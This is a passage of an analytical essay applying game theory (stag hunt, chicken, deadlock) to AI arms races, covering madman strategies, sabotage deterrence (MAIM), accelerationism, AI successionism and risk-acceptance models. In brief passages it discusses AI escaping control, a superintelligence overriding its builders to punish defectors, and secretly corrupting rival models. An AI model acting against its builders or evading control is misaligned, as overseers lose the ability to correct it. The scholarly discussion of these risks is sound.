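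Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.08 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1 percent of governments always build. A government with a cost of 8 will hold back if it is at least 20 percent confident that its rival will, while one with a cost of 1 needs 91 percent confidence. The 1 percent chance of facing a government that always builds leads those with costs below about 0.18 to build too, which raises the share to 2.2 percent. That larger share leads governments with slightly higher costs to build. The share reaches 11 percent after five rounds of this reasoning, 40 percent after ten and 100 percent after fourteen. Building is the only equilibrium, although in 98 percent of pairs both governments would prefer that neither built.

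The spread of costs causes the collapse. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every cost c, the share of governments with a lower cost is at least c/d. If 1 percent always built and the other 99 percent had costs between 4 and 6, nobody else's cost would be low enough for fear of that 1 percent to make them build. An advisor therefore needs to estimate how likely the rival is to be nearly aggressive, as well as how likely it is to be an outright aggressor.

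Openness by one side can also stop the spread. In the example, if everybody knows that one government's cost is above 0.18, that government can hold back, and so can any rival that isn't an outright aggressor. An honest advisor can therefore recommend that the principal make its own reasons for restraint easy for outsiders to check, which does not depend on the rival's cooperation.

Talk can repair the situation too, but not in the obvious way. If tough governments admitted to being tough and the rest said they were peaceful, the admission would provoke the rival to arm, so tough governments would lie. Baliga and Sjöström find a different equilibrium with two messages, "dove" and "hawk":

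- Governments with high costs say "dove" and hold back if the rival says the same.
- Governments with very low costs also say "dove", but build anyway.
- Governments with costs in between say "hawk". They hold back if the rival also says "hawk".
- If one side says "dove" and the other "hawk", both build.

The in-between governments are willing to reveal themselves because they care most about matching the rival's move. Once they have done so, a government that hears "dove" knows its rival is not one of them. This leaves a gap in the range of the rival's possible costs, which stops the fear from spreading.

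In the numerical example, about 80 percent of governments are sincere doves, 14 percent are insincere doves and 6 percent are hawks. With talk, both sides hold back in 65 percent of pairs, up from none. In 22 percent of pairs, an insincere dove builds while a sincere one holds back. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no form of talk can completely prevent such exploitation, but as aggressors become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls toward zero. Talk does not guarantee this result, because there are always equilibria where both sides ignore the messages.

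An honest advisor would give different kinds of government different advice about what to say. It would tell a government with very low costs to make a friendly statement and then race, since it owes the truth to that government and not to the rival. Baliga and Sjöström see Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example of this strategy. Britain had made a sincere friendly approach in 1912, when Winston Churchill proposed a pause in building battleships, but Germany responded with hostility and the naval race went on.

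## Chicken: yielding, commitment and the value of appearing reckless

In a game of chicken, an honest advisor recommends the opposite of what it expects the rival to do. In the earlier example, where one racer creates a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and two create 30 percent, T is 0.5, R is 0, S is −1.4 and P is −2.7. A player whose rival races therefore does better to yield than to race too. In that model such payoffs arise only if two racers create more than twice the risk of one, but people often use the word "chicken" more loosely. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, fears that AI developers will continue "the current game of chicken" long after it stops being prudent.

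### Why mutual restraint does not last

If both governments hold back, either can raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5 by racing alone, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. In each of the game's two pure-strategy equilibria, one side races and the other yields. Honest advisors that know which side will race can therefore prevent mutual racing, but they cannot bring about mutual restraint unless the payoffs change.

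Reassurance also backfires in chicken. Proof that the rival has stopped makes racing the better choice, whereas in a stag hunt it favors holding back. A government that convincingly promises restraint therefore gives its rival a reason to race. With these payoffs, the advisor recommends racing whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is above (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)) = 1.3 / 1.8, or 72 percent.

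Two identical governments have no obvious way to settle who yields. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, called a *mixed* equilibrium, each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between racing and holding back. Each side holds back 72 percent of the time, so both hold back 52 percent of the time, exactly one races 40 percent of the time, and both race 8 percent of the time. Each government's expected payoff is −0.39. The percentages can also describe each government's uncertainty about what its rival will do, since governments do not actually make such decisions at random.

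The mixed equilibrium changes in a surprising way as mutual racing becomes more dangerous. The table keeps the risk from a lone racer at 5 percent.

| Risk if both race | Each side holds back | Both race | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 72% | 8% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 86% | 2% | 2.2% |

The more dangerous a joint race would be, the lower the overall risk, because both sides race less often. An honest advisor that discovers a greater danger and tells both sides helps them both. Safety research that made joint racing less dangerous, without making a lone racer any safer, would raise the overall risk. Neither effect appears if the two sides already know who will yield, because then one side races alone and the risk is 5 percent in every row.

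An advisor that both governments trust could help them do better than in the mixed equilibrium. The advisor secretly draws one of three plans: both hold back (57 percent), only the first government races (22 percent), or only the second does (22 percent). It then tells each government only its own part. A government told to race knows that the other will hold back, so it races. A government told to hold back is 72 percent sure that the other was told the same, which is just low enough for it to obey. The two never race together, and each has an expected payoff of −0.20 instead of −0.39. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. It works only if the advisor keeps the plan secret, because a government told to hold back would race if it learned that its rival would hold back too.

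### The driver who throws away the steering wheel

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described how a driver could win at chicken. The driver arrives visibly drunk, wears very dark glasses and, once the car is moving fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. An opponent who sees this has to swerve. Kahn added that the trick fails if the opponent is not watching, or if the opponent tries it too.

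In the example, if a government visibly and irreversibly commits to racing before its rival chooses, the rival can get −1.4 by yielding or −2.7 by racing too. The rival yields, and the table shows that the committed government gets 0.5, more than it would get from mutual restraint.

| Game | Commits to racing | Commits to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | −0.45 | −1.4 |
| Stag hunt (20% risk) | −1.8 | 0 |
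| Chicken (5% alone, 30% together) | 0.5 | −1.4 |

A government in a stag hunt should make its restraint as visible and irreversible as possible. In chicken, that would be a serious mistake, because the rival would exploit it. An advisor that misjudges the game can therefore do great harm by recommending a commitment.

An honest advisor has an uncomfortable role in Chicken. If the rival has irreversibly committed to not yielding, the advisor tells its principal to yield, because losing 1.4 is better than losing 2.7. If neither side has committed yet, the advisor may tell its principal to commit first, or to appear committed.

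A principal can gain from looking committed even if its rival only partly believes it. The rival does better to yield once it thinks there is more than a 28 percent chance that the principal will race. If joint racing carried a 50 percent risk, that threshold would fall to 14 percent. Daniel Ellsberg made this point about nuclear blackmail in a 1959 lecture, which *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) describes as the first full statement of the idea. Ellsberg's blackmailer wins by seeming "convincingly mad", either because the victim sees at least a small chance that the blackmailer will do anything, or because the blackmailer seems coolly calculating and does not appear to mind war. Ellsberg later told McManus that this was a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not a recommendation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the same period that some attributes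 of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in a conflict.

### Advisors that rivals can inspect

Unlike a human advisor, an AI advisor could be open to inspection. If a rival could test a copy of the advisor or read its instructions, it would learn whether the principal's recklessness was real. If the advisor was honest, the rival would see that it recommends yielding to an opponent that is certain to race. The rival would then commit to racing, and the principal would be left with a payoff of −1.4.

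The principal could respond by installing a different advisor, one that recommends racing whatever happens and that nobody can overrule. Voters do something like this when they elect a hardliner to negotiate for them. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, list the choice of a hawkish agent among the ways to make an aggressive move. But the rival can do the same. If both sides choose their advisors at the same time and then inspect each other's, they face a new game:

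| | Rival's advisor adapts | Rival's advisor always says race |
|---|---|---|
| **Own advisor adapts** | −0.39 | −1.4 |
| **Own advisor always says race** | 0.5 | −2.7 |

This game is also chicken, with higher stakes. In its mixed equilibrium, each side installs the stubborn advisor 41 percent of the time. The chance of mutual racing rises from 8 to 19 percent, and each side's expected payoff falls from −0.39 to −0.80. The ability to commit helps a government that has it alone but hurts both governments when both have it.

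Inspection also allows a better arrangement, in which each side installs an advisor that holds back if the other side's advisor follows the same rule and races otherwise. A government facing such an advisor gets 0 by adopting the rule, −1.4 by keeping an adaptable advisor and −2.7 by installing a stubborn one. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once. But this works only if the advisor would carry out its threat to race. Against a stubborn rival, that would leave its principal with −2.7, when yielding would give −1.4. An honest advisor could recommend adopting the rule in advance but could not recommend following through in a crisis, so the principal would have to give up the power to change its mind.

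Manheim's proposal aims for a similar effect through public agreement. Governments and developers would declare in advance that anyone who defects should lose more than they could gain by defecting. In chicken, a fairly small penalty would be enough. If racing alone carried a penalty of 0.6, T would fall to −0.1, and restraint would be best whatever the rival did. The same penalty only turned the earlier prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where restraint required 90 percent confidence that the rival would also hold back. It is hard to find anyone who could punish the winner of a race to superintelligence. Manheim proposes that the superintelligence itself do so, since it would know from the agreement how people wanted it to remedy the defection. That works only if the AI gives the wider agreement more weight than the wishes of whoever built it.

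The prospect of a more destructive conflict may not make rivals more careful when commitments can extract concessions. Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model two players who can each challenge the other, which commits the challenger to fight unless the opponent gives way. Making conflict more destructive makes both players more hawkish, because an opponent who fears the fight more will concede more to avoid it. In the AI example the winner's prize is fixed, so greater danger only discourages racing. Baliga and Sjöström's model fits better if the side that yields must also hand over chips, territory or markets, in amounts that depend on how much it fears the conflict.

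### How an outsider's message works in each game

Third parties try to influence races too. In the 2012 paper, Baliga and Sjöström add a third player to their model of an arms race with hidden costs, and extend it to cases that resemble chicken. Before countries A and B choose a hawkish or a dovish action, an "extremist" who knows country A's leader well sends one public message. The extremist is either a provocateur, who wants A's leader to be aggressive, or a pacifist, who wants that leader to be peaceful. Both types want country B to be peaceful. Everyone knows what the extremist wants and the message is only talk, yet it can change what both countries do.

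In the version that resembles a stag hunt, only the provocateur has any influence. The provocateur acts when A's leader is a moderate who would normally hold back but would turn aggressive out of fear. B's leader understands this and becomes aggressive, and A's leader then does the same. One of the paper's examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which helped to start the Second Intifada. If the provocateur says nothing, B's leader can infer that A's leader is not one of these moderates, and becomes more aggressive than if there had been no provocateur. Both countries would be better off without the provocateur, even when A's leader is a hawk. A pacifist has no effect, because a pacifist would send the most calming message whatever A's leader was like, and B's leader would learn nothing from it.

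In the version that resembles chicken, the provocateur loses influence and the pacifist gains it. The provocateur always wants B to back down, so he always sends the same message, and B's leader ignores it. The pacifist organizes a peace rally when A's leader is tough but would yield to a determined opponent. B's leader learns from the rally that A will back down and becomes aggressive, and A's leader yields. Country B gains and country A loses, so A's leader would like to ban the rallies. The pacifist's overall effect on the likelihood of conflict is unclear in the model, since one side becomes more peaceful and the other bolder.

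A campaign for a unilateral pause in AI development would work like such a rally if the rival learned from it only that the government was about to give in. But campaigners who publish evidence of danger change what both governments expect to lose by racing, and may change which game they are playing. The model leaves this out. It also requires the two countries to be fairly sure which game they are in. Both kinds of influence disappear when there is too much doubt about whether pressure makes an opponent back down or fight harder. Baliga and Sjöström recall that Americans disagreed about this throughout the Cold War.

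### Do leaders gain by seeming mad?

Richard Nixon named the strategy the "madman theory" when he told an aide that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". The evidence that this impression helps is weak. Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of nuclear coercion, cited by McManus, found that Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. In psychology experiments on negotiation, however, people who showed anger or unstable emotions won larger concessions.

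McManus argues that the answer depends on the kind of madness, and illustrates four kinds with case studies of how adversaries saw a leader.

| | Limited to one issue or situation | Extends to everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculates, but from extreme preferences** | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| **Does not weigh consequences** | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

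On this account, the most useful reputation is for caring far too much about one issue while calculating normally about everything else. The opponent believes the threat and can also believe that conceding on that issue will be enough. Four cases cannot prove this, and McManus says other factors also affected how each crisis ended. Hitler's adversaries saw his aims as limited at first, but not later.

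In a larger test, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2021) used news reports to code leaders' reputations for madness and compared these with their success at deterring challenges in general and bargaining in crises. The corrected results show that perceived madness clearly harms general deterrence and usually either harms crisis bargaining or has no significant effect on it. It may help in a crisis when the reputation is slight and the leader's country is relatively weak militarily. In later survey experiments, perceived madness brought limited advantages against foreign adversaries, but significant barriers at home undermined the strategy.

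McManus attributes the harm in crises to a commitment problem. An opponent who thinks a leader is mad takes the leader's threats more seriously but, according to CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk on the same research, has less faith in any promise of peace. A reputation for madness therefore makes the opponent think the leader is more likely to race, which favors yielding, but it also lowers S, the opponent's payoff from yielding. If a government in the AI example expected to lose another 1.3 to further demands after it gave in, S would fall to −2.7, the same as P. Any greater loss would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would race. The problem could arise with President Trump. According to Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), an opinion piece, his announcements of impending peace with Iran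 were each followed by more military action.

This evidence concerns threats of war, not AI, and leaders who seem mad may also differ from other leaders in other ways. LSE (2017), an article on an early version of the research, adds that real madness probably leads to strategic errors. Still, the evidence suggests that an honest advisor should seldom recommend seeming mad. At most, the advisor might recommend seeming unyielding on AI alone, with a believable promise to stop there.

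### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for using threats in an AI race. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model and escalate to missile strikes on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the same arrangement as a possible default and says it can be stable if each side can see what the other is building and stop it.

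Whether this is a game of chicken depends on whether each state would rather submit than go to war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the argument for a case in which the United States is ahead. China would rather risk war than submit to American superintelligence, and the United States would rather accept limits on AI than fight China. If so, only the United States would yield in a crisis, so it accepts limits beforehand. Wildeford and Delaney doubt the claim about China. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. If both sides would rather yield than fight, they are in a game of chicken, and China's threat may be a bluff.

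In the example, a small risk of war is enough to deter sabotage. Suppose that a state's payoff is −1.4 if its rival races alone and −9 if there is a war, the same as in a catastrophe, and that sabotage has an 80 percent chance of ending the project if no war follows. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 13 percent. If sabotage works only half the time, the limit is 8 percent. The leading state could therefore protect its project by persuading its rival that there is a modest chance of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy like this for the United States, which they call risky. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its data centers and hide how far the work has come. If China had also committed itself to sabotage, neither state would be able to yield.

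A credible threat might still fail to deter. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics from RAND, who point out that a state that stops its project gives up about as much as it would lose through sabotage. In the example, if sabotage has an 80 percent chance of ending a lone racer's project and does no other harm, racing alone is still worth 0.1, against 0 for holding back. To deter the racer, successful sabotage would have to cause a further loss of more than 0.125, such as the money already spent on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a determined racer, which has to spend resources on protecting its project and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also expect states to use the threat of sabotage as a basis for inspections and enforceable agreements.

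Kahn's warning about an opponent who is not watching applies especially here. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no comparable event marks when AI progress becomes intolerable, so a state can approach superintelligence in small steps that each seem too minor to fight over. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies two possible errors: a state may miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack without reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence works only if the people who matter on each side already believe in it. They expect it to slow AI development for a while but not halt it permanently, because developers will eventually be able to do without large data centers.

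Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, arguing that most projections give rivals months or years to respond before it produces superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness, since American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and still no one has taken down the US power grid. They argue that MAIM should not have to meet the standards of nuclear deterrence because it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterward. That answers the objection that a state might not know whom to punish, but not the objection about false alarms, since a state that must act early has to act on weaker evidence.

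Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He instead proposes formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, better intelligence, continued investment and a society that can withstand AI-related harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. In the game, resilience raises S, because a country that can protect itself loses less if it yields while its rival races. But a reckless rival then has more reason to expect it to yield. Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If a rival's lead could become decisive within months, neither promises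 nor resilience would remove the fear that leads to a first strike.

Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which neither the United States nor China needs to bluff when it threatens sabotage, because sabotage is the dominant strategy and neither would swerve. Root then adds, one at a time, the arrival of "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in simpler games, but it does not do so here. Only a final extension, which adds a growing risk of misuse, misalignment and proliferation for both sides, could create conditions for cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation.

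## Deadlock: actors who would race even if everyone else stopped

A deadlocked player would rather see both sides race than both sides stop. In the earlier example with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a mild penalty for losing, racing alone is worth 0.8 (T), mutual racing 0.065 (P), mutual restraint 0 (R) and holding back alone −0.67 (S). An honest advisor recommends racing, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. But unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlocked player would refuse a treaty that bound both sides, because it would replace a payoff of 0.065 with 0.

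Most of the tools that help in other games therefore fail. Inspections alone help no more than they do in a prisoner's dilemma, and a threat to answer racing with racing doesn't deter a player who prefers mutual racing to the agreement. A fine of more than 0.8 on anyone who races would make restraint the better choice, but deadlocked players would never agree to it, so somebody with power over them would have to impose it. A government can do that to companies, but nobody can do it to two great powers.

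### Deadlock in past arms races

Game theorists have written little about deadlock because its outcome is obvious. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, thinks this neglect has misled students of international politics. Following the political scientist Harrison Wagner, he advises, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock", and only then puzzling over why two states failed to reach a goal they shared. If either state is in deadlock, an agreement is pointless, since a treaty has to benefit both.

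It is hard to say how many past arms races were deadlocks. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, examine races that did not end in war and classify each side's preferences separately, so one state can be deadlocked while its rival is not. They cite political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight such races, from France and England in 1840 to the United States and the Soviet Union after 1946. At least three ended with negotiated limits on warships: Argentina and Chile in 1902, the United States and Japan in 1922, and the United States and Britain in 1930. Deadlocked governments would have had no reason to accept those limits, though some of these governments may have been deadlocked earlier and changed their preferences after years of expensive shipbuilding.

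A refusal is harder to interpret than a treaty. Germany may have rejected Churchill's proposed pause in battleship building because it wanted the race or because it distrusted the offer. Downs and colleagues list strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control among the sources of uncertainty in arms races.

### Accelerationism

In the prize-and-risk model, mutual racing is better than mutual restraint when the risk q is below (W + L) / (W + L + 2|D|). With W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = −9, the limit is 2.7 percent. A player can be deadlocked because it thinks the risk is below the limit, or because it values the outcomes in a way that raises the limit.

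Accelerationists usually think the risk is tiny. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in the 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that it is a "category error" to expect AI to decide to kill people, because it is not a living thing that evolved to compete for survival. Fortune (2023) reports that Andreessen accepts that AI makes cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, but thinks people can build AI defenses, such as systems for proving who someone is and which content is real. Andreessen ends the essay by urging companies, scientists and governments "to drive American and Western AI to absolute global dominance".

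The last part of the essay would also support racing in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt against a rival who is expected to race, so the deadlock comes from the earlier part. If AI is safe and its benefits spread widely, a world in which both sides race is better than one in which neither does, and China's behavior no longer matters to the choice. The argument about safety is the weak point, because the danger that AI safety researchers describe requires only a machine that pursues a goal its builders didn't intend and is capable enough to keep them from stopping it, whether or not it is alive or hostile.

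Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. Its adherents argue from thermodynamics that life and civilization grow by capturing more and more energy, that technology and markets continue this process, and that trying to stop it is futile and harmful. On this view, stopping is itself a disaster. If a player values mutual restraint at −1 instead of 0, the limit in the example rises from 2.7 to 13.5 percent.

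Critics can reply that a natural tendency isn't necessarily good. An advisor can also ask what kind of restraint the player means. A halt to all technology might well deserve a value of −1, but a limit on the most powerful new models would leave existing AI in use and most research untouched, so someone who fears stagnation has much less reason to oppose it.

### AI as humanity's successor

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* mentions "AI successionists", who favor replacing the human race with AIs. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for a succession to AI and not resist it. The case rests on a comparison with parents, who expect their children to outlive them and hope they will surpass them. If what matters about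 people is their intelligence and what they do with it, more capable minds could carry this on, whatever they are made of.

Someone who holds this view does not count loss of control as a catastrophe. Suppose D is 0.5 instead of −9, and losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good (L = −1). At a 20 percent risk of losing control, T is 0.9, P is 0.1, R is 0 and S is −0.7, which is a deadlock. A warning that the risk is really 50 percent would make mutual racing more attractive to this player, raising its value to 0.25, while making it less attractive to everyone else.

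Evidence about what the successors would be like could still matter. An AI that escapes control because its training went wrong might have no experiences at all, or might use its resources for something no human would find worthwhile. If a good successor is worth 0.5 and any other kind is worth −9, losing control is better than not building only if the player is at least about 95 percent sure of getting a good one. The comparison with parenthood is strained, because children do not usually take their parents' place by force.

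The view also gives little reason to hurry. If successors could flourish for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of that value, and a small improvement in the odds of getting good successors would matter far more.

### Accepting the risk for the sake of speed

Other authors accept that AI could kill everyone and ask how much risk its benefits would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until

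value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk

where the left side is measured in years of consumption. The right side is 10. In the United States the left side is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the AI eventually stops being worth the risk.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should run the AI for four and a half years, become 57 percent richer and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side of the equation is only 5, so society should not start.

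Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because the satisfaction people can get from consumption has a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life. Halving a yearly death rate of 1 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

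*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this reasoning further. Bostrom, a philosopher, is best known for warning about extinction, but this paper considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. It compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If q is the risk of extinction, launching then raises life expectancy when (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any q below 97 percent.

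This is the threshold q* = W / (W + |D|) from the earlier model, with W = 1,360 years gained and |D| = 40 years lost. In the earlier examples, the loss from catastrophe was 9 times the gain from victory, but here it is one thirty-fourth of the gain. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The choice is not only between now and never, since safety work can reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom derives the best delay as

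t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (2.5 and 0.07 percent). The formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r) and then launching. The table applies it to several cases.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
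|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety work makes little progress, waiting barely lowers the risk while people keep dying, so launching is optimal under the formula even at a 50 percent risk of extinction. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast.

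Bostrom's argument leads to deadlock if restraint means a permanent ban, but not if it means a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety work halves it every year. A permanent ban gives the average person 40 years of life, while an immediate launch gives an 80 percent chance of 1,400 years, or 1,120 on average. Somebody who accepts these numbers would refuse a ban even if everyone else complied. But a pause of 2.6 years gives 1,271 years, so the same person would welcome a treaty for a short pause. Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the point where artificial general intelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the real system. If the United States and China were level at that point, Bostrom suggests, they could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking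 that the biggest AI centers were idle. But he also warns that such a pact could create a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat, and that a temporary pause could become permanent.

### Objections to the calculation

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work put at the center. Suppose instead that a planner cares only about humanity's survival, that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year, and that successful AI would cut this to 0.01 percent. If safety work reduces AI risk by 10 percent a year, then by the same formula the planner should launch once the risk is below 0.8 percent instead of 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, the wait grows from 8 months to about 30 years.

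Responding to a similar complaint in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse the focus on existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible and complicated ethics.

Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what existing people want. If offered a chance of living to 1,000 in exchange for a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone in 2030, most would think the question mad. Nobody has asked them, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom could answer that people may misjudge their own interests, as he does in response to the idea that life beyond about 70 adds little. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining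 year in exchange for excellent health. That shows that old people value the life they have, but not that they would risk it, and everyone else's, for a longer one.

Jones names another gap in this kind of model, which treats the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Jones's models also leave out the option of waiting until safety work has reduced the danger. Houlden's extension of ‘The AI Dilemma’ (2024) adds that option, and a correction in 2025 found that a pause is best in some cases.

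Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. An individual is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is, so the individual loses more by waiting. Leaders may find this selfish reasoning more persuasive than is good for humanity. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because a selfish leader may respond to a safer technology by launching it sooner.

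### When only one side is deadlocked

Suppose one government has the deadlock payoffs from the start of this section. Its rival believes the risk is 20 percent and has the stag hunt payoffs from the earlier example (T = −1, R = 0, P = −1.8, S = −2.6). The first government races whatever its rival does, so the rival races too, because it gets −1.8 by racing and −2.6 by holding back. The outcome would be the same if the first government had prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

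The stag hunter can still try to buy restraint by offering trade concessions, chips or money for as long as the deadlocked government holds back. If both sides value the offer equally, it has to be worth more than 0.8, or the deadlocked government would do better to race alone. It also has to be worth less than 1, or the stag hunter would rather race alone than make the offer. Any value in between makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. At 0.9, the deadlocked government gets 0.9 instead of 0.065, and the stag hunter gets −0.9 instead of −1.8. Oye calls this kind of bargain issue linkage.

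The stag hunter should share its evidence before paying its rival. The two governments disagree about the risk, and at most one of them can be right. If the stag hunter convinces its rival that the risk is 15 percent, the rival is also in a stag hunt and doesn't need a bribe.

### Conviction, bluff and commercial interest

The possibility of being paid gives a stag hunter a reason to pretend to be deadlocked, but the bluff is dangerous. The rival in the example will hold back only if it is at least 44 percent sure that the other side will too, so a convincing show of indifference to danger may lead it to race instead of offering to pay.

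One way to test a claim of deadlock is to ask a government or company what it would do if its stated reason for racing disappeared, for example if China verifiably stopped. If it gives a new reason to continue, it is probably deadlocked. A better test is to offer a binding agreement with strong inspections, which a player in a prisoner's dilemma would accept and a deadlocked player would refuse. A player holding out for payment would also refuse, however, so refusal alone proves little.

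Liability is another way to test whether a company believes its own claim that the risk is negligible. A company that believes this should lose little by accepting full responsibility for any catastrophe its AI causes. If it lobbies for an exemption, it may expect more danger than it admits, though it may just fear unfounded lawsuits.

A company that races for profit can be in a real deadlock. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no argument about the public good changes their profits. A company may still be insincere about its motive if it tells the public that speed saves lives when it mainly wants the revenue. The real motive matters for choosing a remedy, because a company that races for money will respond to a tax or a fine, while one whose leaders think they are curing disease may respond to evidence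 that a short pause would save more lives.

### What an honest advisor can still say

An advisor can help a deadlocked principal most by correcting its estimates. Evidence that the risk is 5 percent instead of 2 would give the government in the example a reason to want a treaty with strong enforcement, and at 15 percent good verification might be enough. The advisor can also correct a mistaken idea of what a treaty would require, since a principal that would reject a ban might accept a two-year pause.

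An advisor on one side can even help the other side see its interests correctly. Oye's example is the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), in which American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. The other side has reason to suspect such a lesson from a competitor, so evidence it can check for itself is more useful than argument.

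The advisor must also report good news. If new research shows that the risk is 1 percent rather than 5, a government in a prisoner's dilemma may find itself in a deadlock game instead and lose interest in a treaty it had wanted. Hiding the result to save the treaty would be manipulation, even if the advisor believed that hiding it would make the rest of the world safer.

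## Firms that automate decisions because their rivals do

Deadlock may be common among ordinary companies that let AI set prices, answer customers or approve loans. Their rivalry, unlike the race to superintelligence, has already produced data on who gains and who loses.

### Running to stay in the same place

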